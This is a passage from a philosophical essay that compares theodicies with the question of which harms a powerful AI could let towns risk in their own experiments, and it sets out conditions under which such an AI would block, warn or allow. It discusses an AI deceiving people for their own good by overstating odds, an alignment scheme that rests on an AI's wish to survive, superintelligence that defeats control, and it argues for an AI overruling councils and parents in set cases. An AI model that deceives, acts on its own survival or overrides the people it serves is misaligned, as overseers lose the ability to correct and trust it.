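Adams thinks God must defeat such evils in the life of each person who suffers them. According to *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat*, outweighing them with other benefits isn't enough. A large payment might outweigh an injury by leaving the victim better off overall, but the injury remains a pure loss. God defeats the injury only if he enables the victim to make it part of a life story that she herself sees as good and meaningful. *On Letting Go of Theodicy* reports that Adams believes closeness to God after death will eventually heal victims so deeply that they stop wishing they had never suffered these evils.

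An AI might sometimes achieve something like this. Many people with spinal injuries build lives they value, and an AI could help by providing care, money and suitable work. But it couldn't guarantee success, and it could do nothing for anyone who died. Adams's standard may be too strict for any earthly authority, since no government can promise as much to everyone who will die on a new road. Meeting it also isn't enough to justify the AI's silence, because a woman who came to value her life in a wheelchair might still want to know why the AI didn't warn the crew.

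### Whether any line is arbitrary

Van Inwagen replies to the problem of evil with a story that he thinks may be true for all anyone knows. In the story, humans have turned away from God and can return only by freely coming to love him again. To want this, they must know that separation from him means living in a world of horrors. If God cancelled every horror by a miracle, people would be content with their lives and his plan to bring them back would fail.

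A critic could accept all this and still ask why God didn't prevent one particular horror, since his plan would surely have worked just as well without it. Van Inwagen considers a real crime in which a man maimed a young woman and left her to die. He answers that the critic could ask the same about the next horror, and the one after that, until there were none left. The Gifford Lectures summary of his book includes, as part of his story, the claim that there is no minimum justifiable amount of suffering. *On Evil's Vague Necessity* defines the minimum he rejects as the smallest amount of evil beyond which any more would be unnecessary for God's purposes. Similarly, no exact number of raindrops is the fewest a country needs to stay fertile. If there is no minimum, God has to draw a line somewhere, and wherever he draws it, he will permit some horrors he could have prevented without loss to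 his plan.

One reply is that even when a boundary is vague, a line can be clearly in the wrong place. An examiner may set the pass mark at 50 rather than 51 without being able to justify the choice, but not at 95. Even if there is no exact minimum number of horrors needed to show people what life without God is like, a tenth of the actual number might be plenty. Some philosophers also think that vague words have exact boundaries that people can't discover. If they are right, an omniscient God would know those boundaries and wouldn't need an arbitrary line, though an AI might.

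Any limit on the towns' trials would be arbitrary in this way. If the AI forbade trials it expected to add more than five serious injuries, a patient hurt in a permitted trial could say that a limit of four would have served just as well. She might be right, but someone hurt under a limit of four could say the same about a limit of three. Her complaint doesn't show that the towns should allow no trials at all.

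However, van Inwagen's argument works only if the purpose requires some harm. In his account, God can't rescue everyone, because people have to live among real horrors to learn what separation from God means. But if the towns can learn as much from a published near miss as from an injury, the least harm that serves the AI's purpose is zero. The AI can then apply the critic's reasoning to each patient in turn, until nobody is getting hurt.

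### What changes when the agent is an AI

An omniscient God learns nothing from experiments. He would know without a trial whether the town could get down to 90 injuries a year, and he could tell the council. Swinburne thinks not even God can be sure of a free choice before someone makes it, but God would still know how well the video link works. Swinburne argues that it is good for people to begin in ignorance, so that they can choose whether to look for the truth. An AI has a simpler defence for tolerating harm, because neither it nor anyone else knows whether the new system will work. This defence gets weaker as the AI's forecasts improve. An AI that knew everything would need reasons like Hick's and Swinburne's.

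Some of those reasons are available only to God. Swinburne says that nobody else would have the right to allow suffering like that in the Nazi camps. He bases this right on God having given people their lives and everything good in them, and he thinks parents have a much weaker right of the same kind over their children. An AI didn't create the people it protects. It might benefit them, for example by curing their diseases, but a surgeon who saves a man's life doesn't gain the right to let him suffer later for other people's good.

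Van Inwagen discusses a doctor who could relieve a woman's angina but withholds the drug because the pain will make her stop smoking and lose weight. He allows that this may be insufferably paternalistic and that some people would call it playing God, but he doubts that it is wrong for God to act as God. An AI that let a town suffer in order to improve the town would be in the doctor's position.

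*A Deontological Theodicy?* suggests that God may allow an evil if he could prevent it only by doing something he has no right to do, even if the world is worse as a result. By the same reasoning, an AI with no right to overrule an elected council could let it begin a bad plan, but this wouldn't excuse the AI for keeping quiet when a patient needs rescuing.

Hick, Swinburne and Adams all rely on an afterlife to make things right for people whose lives end badly. An AI can't promise one.

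*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the world is a simulation whose value lies in training humanity. Unlike an omniscient God, whoever runs the simulation gets useful information from it, and so may tolerate some harm. An AI inside the simulation should inflict none, because it can't tell how much harm would lead the simulator to intervene or end the run, which would also end the AI. This argument relies partly on the AI's concern for its own survival, which seems a poor foundation for protecting people. It also concerns harm that an AI inflicts, so it doesn't settle what an AI should do about the town's own plan.

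Believers often don't claim to know God's reasons. Van Inwagen calls his story a defence rather than a theodicy because he offers it only as a real possibility. He compares it to defending a mother who left her two young children alone at night. A friend might suggest that one child had fallen ill and she had gone for help because she had no phone. The friend doesn't know that this happened, but the story is plausible enough to stop others from condemning her, at least until they can ask her the next day.

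Hick thought God had to stay partly hidden to leave people free, but an AI has no such reason to hide. It could announce beforehand which harms it would allow and why, report every case afterwards, and answer questions from the people who were hurt. If it broke its own rules, they could demand compensation, and the towns could replace it.

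## Which harms could be tolerated and on what conditions

An AI that published its rules on tolerated harm would have to state its limits. Political philosophers and research ethicists have suggested several. The AI could insist on a set of protections that applies everywhere and that no experiment may breach. It could tolerate harm only to people who are free to leave, or who know the risk and accept it. It could rule out permanent harms and harms that spread, require compensation for victims, or require people to test new ideas in controlled trials.

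### A floor with free choice above it

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) proposes a "framework for utopia". He does not believe that one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, so his utopia consists of many communities, which people join and leave as they like. A central authority stops the communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and protects anyone who wants to leave. Within those limits, a community may ban books or make its members share all their income.

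Nozick thinks that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, people could find it only by elimination. They can filter out bad societies by recognising what is unacceptable, without knowing what the best one looks like, as a designer would need to. This fits premise 1, that no planner can foresee everything a society will need. Nozick also insists that ideas be tried in practice, "not merely simulated on a computer".

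But he doesn't defend the framework as a way to get more experiments. If that were the aim, he notes, a government might do better to tax people who don't innovate, whereas his framework leaves them free to stagnate. An AI that tolerated harm only to get more experiments would have the same reason to push reluctant towns into trials.

Scott Alexander, who now finds handover plausible, imagined a similar world in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard gives groups of like-minded people ships and directions to empty islands, where each group founds a community with its own rules. A united government forbids war between the islands, stops pollution that crosses the water, and stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen. It also enforces strict laws on raising children and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands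 and how to reach them.

A floor mainly addresses the objection to premise 5, because nobody has to suffer anything below it for other people's benefit. It also weakens premise 3, since a specific ban, such as the one on segregated hospitals, still allows most other differences. It is hard to decide what the floor should cover. A floor that only stopped communities from attacking each other would let the town run its trial on unconscious strangers, while one that covered every preventable serious injury would stop the trial along with most experiments in medicine and transport.

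Alexander describes a choice between two versions of the harm principle. The strict one covers little more than violence and theft. The loose one also covers indirect harms, such as a billboard that leads more people to smoke, and he worries that it would let everyone fight over everyone else's way of life again. A powerful AI would make the loose version even harder to limit, because the AI could foresee some harm from almost anything people do.

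### The right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a liberal society needs to guarantee people almost nothing except the right to leave their group. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the metaphor behind Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*: a liberal society is a sea, and its associations are islands that needn't be liberal themselves. Most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in considering them sufficient. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes him calling exit "the individual's only fundamental right", with any other rights either derived from it or granted by the community.

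If everyone who stays in a community could have left, staying looks a little like consent, which would help with premise 5. Departures also show which communities people dislike, which helps a society learn from variation, as premise 2 requires.

But the people who most need to leave are often the least able to, as the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Girls in patriarchal communities may get little schooling, marry young and grow up believing that their place is at home. *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (Green 1994) extends the concern to dissenters and other minorities within a minority, such as gay members of a conservative church. Leaving a religion or culture is so hard that people who stay haven't necessarily chosen to.

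Fagan distinguishes three obstacles. A community may forbid what a member wants to do, it may threaten to banish her for doing it, or it may have shaped her so deeply that leaving would mean becoming someone else. He illustrates the third with Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. They have the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch women, but many grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that her standing as a mature woman depends on marriage. If a husband beats his wife, her parents may also refuse to take her back because her return would disgrace them.

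Kukathas could reply that people are free if they can act on their preferences, however they came to have them. Fagan accepts that many people leave such communities and do well. He claims only that a theory can't assume everyone has a similar chance of doing so, and the Dutch example supports that claim.

An AI could make leaving easier by providing money, a home and protection from angry relatives. Nozick suggests that a community that changes its rules could pay members who dissent, since telling a newcomer not to join is fairer than telling someone with friends and roots there to leave. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander's united government gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave. But he doubts that many people would use such rights. Canada is next to the United States, with a similar economy and policies that many Americans prefer, yet hardly any of them move there for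 that reason.

A right to leave is also useless against sudden harm, though it can help someone whose community has mistreated her for years. The driver who crashed on the ring road can't leave the town's ambulance service while he is unconscious.

### Warning people and letting them choose

The AI could warn everyone at risk from a dangerous plan and let them decide, instead of blocking it. For an adult who understands and accepts the odds, this removes most of the objection to premise 5 and respects Mill's harm limit. A warning doesn't help patients who never agreed to the town's trial.

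The towns could change the trial so that more of the patients in it had agreed to take part. Suppose a tenth of the residents in each of ten towns signed up beforehand for the new system. Under the old system, these volunteers would have about 100 serious injuries a year, the same as one whole town, so the trial would produce about as much evidence as the council's plan. The expected 17 extra injuries would still occur, but only among people who had accepted the risk. The main drawbacks are that each town would have to run two systems at once and that volunteers may differ from other patients.

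Consent also depends on an honest warning. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by leaving out facts to get someone to abandon a doomed business plan. They therefore want honesty to limit what an AI may do, rather than be one aim it can trade against others. Without that limit, an AI trying to protect patients might tell the council that the plan was 99% likely to fail when its actual estimate was 90%.

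Kazeev and Phan still let the AI choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor can, and that choice can strongly affect people's decisions. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, 44% of participants preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients died, but only 18% did when they read the same figures as survival rates. An AI could reduce its influence by always giving the figures both ways.

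Nozick wouldn't let the authorities require any of this for people joining a new community, because he considers compulsory information and waiting periods paternalistic. That seems too strict for a warning that takes a minute to read and leaves people free to join.

### Permanent harms and harms that spread

A rule against death and permanent injury would make premise 4 safer, because the sum for the hundred towns was most likely to fail when people couldn't undo a mistake. But it would forbid the town's trial, since many spinal injuries are permanent. It would also allow experiments with school timetables but prevent them in fields such as emergency care, where a success could save the most lives. Because almost every activity has some chance of killing somebody, the rule would have to allow small risks up to a stated limit.

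Harms that spread need a stricter rule. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventive policing and global governance. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

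If Bostrom is right, running many independent trials can be dangerous for the same reason it is useful. Ten trials that each have a 10% chance of success have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 0.1% chance a year of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

Preventing this might require close surveillance of everybody, which Bostrom discusses in detail, recognising that such surveillance could also make tyranny easier. An AI with these powers could use them against harmless communes as well as dangerous laboratories, so it would be better to give it a short list of forbidden activities than a general mandate to look for threats.

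The rule also needs to define spreading, because the towns want good ideas to spread. A harm should count as spreading if it reaches people who never chose to adopt anything, as a virus does, or a bank failure that ruins depositors in other towns. A bad ambulance system would not count, because it harms another town only if that town's council copies it.

### Compensation and repair

Compensation addresses the unfairness of making 20 people in one town suffer for what the other towns learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes how Nozick came to treat some rights as claims to due compensation. On this view, taking someone's property without asking can be permissible if the taker compensates them for the loss, although agreeing on terms beforehand is better when feasible. If rights against injury worked the same way, the towns could run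 the trial and pay the victims. If each of the hundred towns had 50,000 people, paying each of the 20 victims $5 million would cost $20 per resident.

The comparison with property is weak, however, because money can't undo a spinal injury, and a payment to a dead person's family doesn't compensate the person who died. Compensation is therefore a good reason to tolerate financial losses but a much weaker reason to tolerate serious injuries. If a trial went ahead, the towns would still owe its victims compensation.

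They would also have to decide who the victims were. If the new system fails, 120 people have serious injuries, of whom 100 would probably have had them anyway, and often nobody could tell which 20 the system had harmed. America's vaccine injury programme handles a similar problem by presuming that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. A tax on each dose pays for the programme. The towns could likewise pay all 120 patients, at a cost of $120 per resident.

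As with bankruptcy and unemployment insurance, it matters who pays. The trial town's council would have more reason to be careful if the town paid, and more reason to volunteer if the other towns paid. Sharing the cost might preserve some of each incentive.

### Controlled trials instead of uncontrolled failures

The council's plan is a poor experiment because one town would change its whole system and compare the results with its own past. In a controlled trial, researchers would randomly assign volunteers or towns to the two systems, decide beforehand what to measure, and let an independent committee stop the trial if the results were bad. If the new system failed, stopping after three months would reduce the extra injuries to about five. Three months of injury figures could easily be misleading, so the committee would also need to count near misses. Such trials weaken premise 3 because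 they preserve variation with less harm. They also support premise 4 by making the lessons more reliable.

But this trial would probably violate the usual ethics of randomized trials. Doctors should assign patients at random only when there is equipoise, which the ethicist Benjamin Freedman defined in 1987 as genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. An AI that people trusted would remove that uncertainty by forecasting a 10% chance that the new system will succeed. The expected number of injuries would be the same under both systems only if that chance were two-thirds, because a two-thirds chance of 10 fewer injuries balances a one-third chance of 20 more. If equipoise is a strict requirement, the towns may run only trials that are not expected to leave patients worse off, and fewer plans will qualify as the AI becomes better at forecasting.

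Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that equipoise is the wrong test, because research has a different purpose from treatment. They think a trial can be ethical if its risks are reasonable for the knowledge it offers and the participants give informed consent. This would allow a trial with volunteers, but many emergency patients can't consent. Since 1996, American regulations have allowed some emergency research without consent, but only for life-threatening conditions where existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves might benefit. Researchers must also consult the community. The town's plan probably wouldn't qualify, because its patients can expect to do worse.

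Public objections are only a rough guide to which trials are wrong. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering subjects from health care to self-driving cars. Participants often accepted imposing either of two policies on everyone, but objected to an experiment comparing them. For example, they might accept a hospital printing safety reminders on doctors' badges or on posters, but object to it testing which worked better. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues, however, found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy it tested.

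If Meyer and her colleagues are right, a council might avoid criticism by imposing an untested system on everyone, though the towns would learn less than they would from an experiment. But Meyer's team studied policies that were unobjectionable on their own. The town's patients would have good reason to object to a system the AI expected to fail, whether or not anyone called it an experiment.

### Who sets the floor

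A uniform minimum standard removes some variation, so nobody can find out what life below it would be like. Often this is no loss. Towns don't need another trial of segregated hospitals, for example. But if the standard wrongly forbids a good way of life, people may never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh gives an example of outsiders misjudging a practice. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wanted to be treated. French feminists who saw the headscarf only as a sign of subordination missed these reasons. Parekh thinks it would be impractical and dangerous to deny minorities group rights until they reform themselves to suit their critics.

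Kazeev and Phan don't trust majorities to set the floor either. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in any given month. They want AI systems to pursue competence while keeping to a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness (predictable rules that apply to everyone). Above this floor, they think an AI should adapt to local customs and to real disagreements, such as those over economic growth and conservation. They answer the objection that this floor is merely Western by arguing that each part has a test other than popularity. For example, a statement is accurate if it matches reality and honest if it matches what the speaker believes.

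This is a reasonable floor for an AI's advice, but it doesn't settle which harms a community may cause. Kazeev and Phan want to judge medical advice by its results, yet they accept that people can disagree about which results matter. Parents who care more about their child's soul than her body may know that she will die without insulin and still refuse it. The floor can protect her only if it includes a moral claim about her interests.

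The floor should be open to correction, since whoever writes it could be wrong. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version with its reasons and letting affected communities challenge it. Nozick suggests that regions could try slightly different frameworks and adjust them as they see how the others work. Towns could also be allowed to raise the floor but not lower it, just as American states can set a minimum wage above the federal one. They could then experiment with more protection, and the national floor could rise if the extra protection worked.

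### Freedom by permission

If a powerful AI enforced these conditions, people might be free only because it let them be. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases this objection on Philip Pettit's republican philosophy, in which being free means not being dominated. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without having to answer to her interests and opinions, even if he never does, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. On this view, a town isn't free if it can run its trial only because the AI tolerates it.

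Sparrow doubts that it is enough for an AI never to want to act against people's interests. People would still be at its mercy unless it was unable to act against them. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge the decisions of whoever holds it and, in the last resort, overthrow them. Since most writers on superintelligence expect it to defeat any attempt at control, he concludes that people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

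This is an objection to the AI's power rather than its restraint, because an AI that prevented every harm would dominate people just as much. But it means an AI can't give people freedom simply by leaving them alone. Sparrow also expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as dogs and cats do to their owners. If councils proposed only plans they thought the AI would like, there would be less variation even if the AI blocked nothing.

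The AI's power would be more like that of an ordinary police force if the towns wrote its rules, courts could overrule it, and people could actually switch it off. Nozick says little about how to control a central authority, because he has nothing special to add to existing work on the subject. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that Kukathas considers even a minimal state a poor guardian for Nozick's framework, partly because its taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus. Kukathas prefers anarchy, but without a guardian, nobody would protect a wife whose family stopped her from leaving. An AI that protected people from domination by husbands, parents and councils would reduce that domination but add its own.

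### Four cases

The table applies the six conditions to the town's plan and three other cases: the sport of solo climbing over empty ground, a sect whose parents refuse all medicine for themselves and their children, and a laboratory that alters viruses to learn which changes would help them spread between people.

| Condition | An adult's dangerous sport | The town case | A sect that refuses medicine for its children | A laboratory making pathogens |
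|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Met: only the climber is at risk | Not met if the floor covers serious injury without consent | Not met | Not met |
| Right to leave | Met: he needn't climb | Not met for patients in an emergency | Not met for young children | Not met: a pandemic could reach anyone |
| Consent and warning | Met if he knows the odds | Met only for volunteers | Not met: parents decide for the child | Met only for staff |
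| No permanent or spreading harm | Not met: he may die | Not met: some injuries are permanent | Not met: children may die, and some diseases spread | Not met |
| Compensation | Insurance can help his family | Possible but incomplete | No use to a child who dies | Impossible on the scale of a pandemic |
| Controlled trial | Unnecessary | Possible with volunteers | Pointless: doctors know what happens without treatment | Possible with viruses that can't spread |
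| Verdict | Warn and allow | Allow only with changes | Treat the child | Block |

A climb that could kill the climber would break a rule against permanent harm, but blocking it would be wrong because he has accepted the risk and nobody else bears it. The rule should therefore protect only people who haven't knowingly accepted the risk. The AI could offer to rescue the climber if he fell, and he could refuse in advance.

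The town is the hardest case. The AI should ask the council to use volunteers, to let it rescue patients whom the system is about to fail, to publish every near miss and to accept an independent committee's decision to stop. The other towns should help compensate anyone who gets hurt. If the council accepted the rescues but refused to limit the trial to volunteers, any extra injuries that the AI couldn't prevent would happen to people who hadn't agreed to the risk, so the AI should probably insist on volunteers. That wouldn't work for a plan that had to cover everyone, such as merging two hospitals. All the towns could agree by vote beforehand to choose by lottery which of them tries such a plan first, but a vote protects patients less than asking each of them for consent.

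The sect's adults can refuse medicine for themselves, but their children are a different case. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1944 that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. In 1998 Seth Asser and Rita Swan examined the deaths of 172 American children whose families had relied on faith healing. They judged that 140 had conditions that more than 90% of patients survive with medical care. Doctors wouldn't learn anything new from another such death. An AI could arrange treatment through a court and return the child to her family, leaving the rest of the sect's way of life alone. The right decision is less clear for a 16-year-old who shares her parents' faith, or for a painful treatment with only a small chance of success.

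Blocking the laboratory could also lead to deaths if its research would have produced a vaccine. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of saving a million people and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 200 million. In expectation, it would save 100,000 people and kill 200,000. It would save more than it killed if the chance of a pandemic were below 0.05%, but nobody could estimate the chance of such a rare event that precisely.

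In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Health workers could vaccinate her contacts because a smallpox vaccine already existed, but a new virus might not have one. The AI should therefore block work that makes viruses spread more easily, while allowing researchers to study viruses that can't spread between people.
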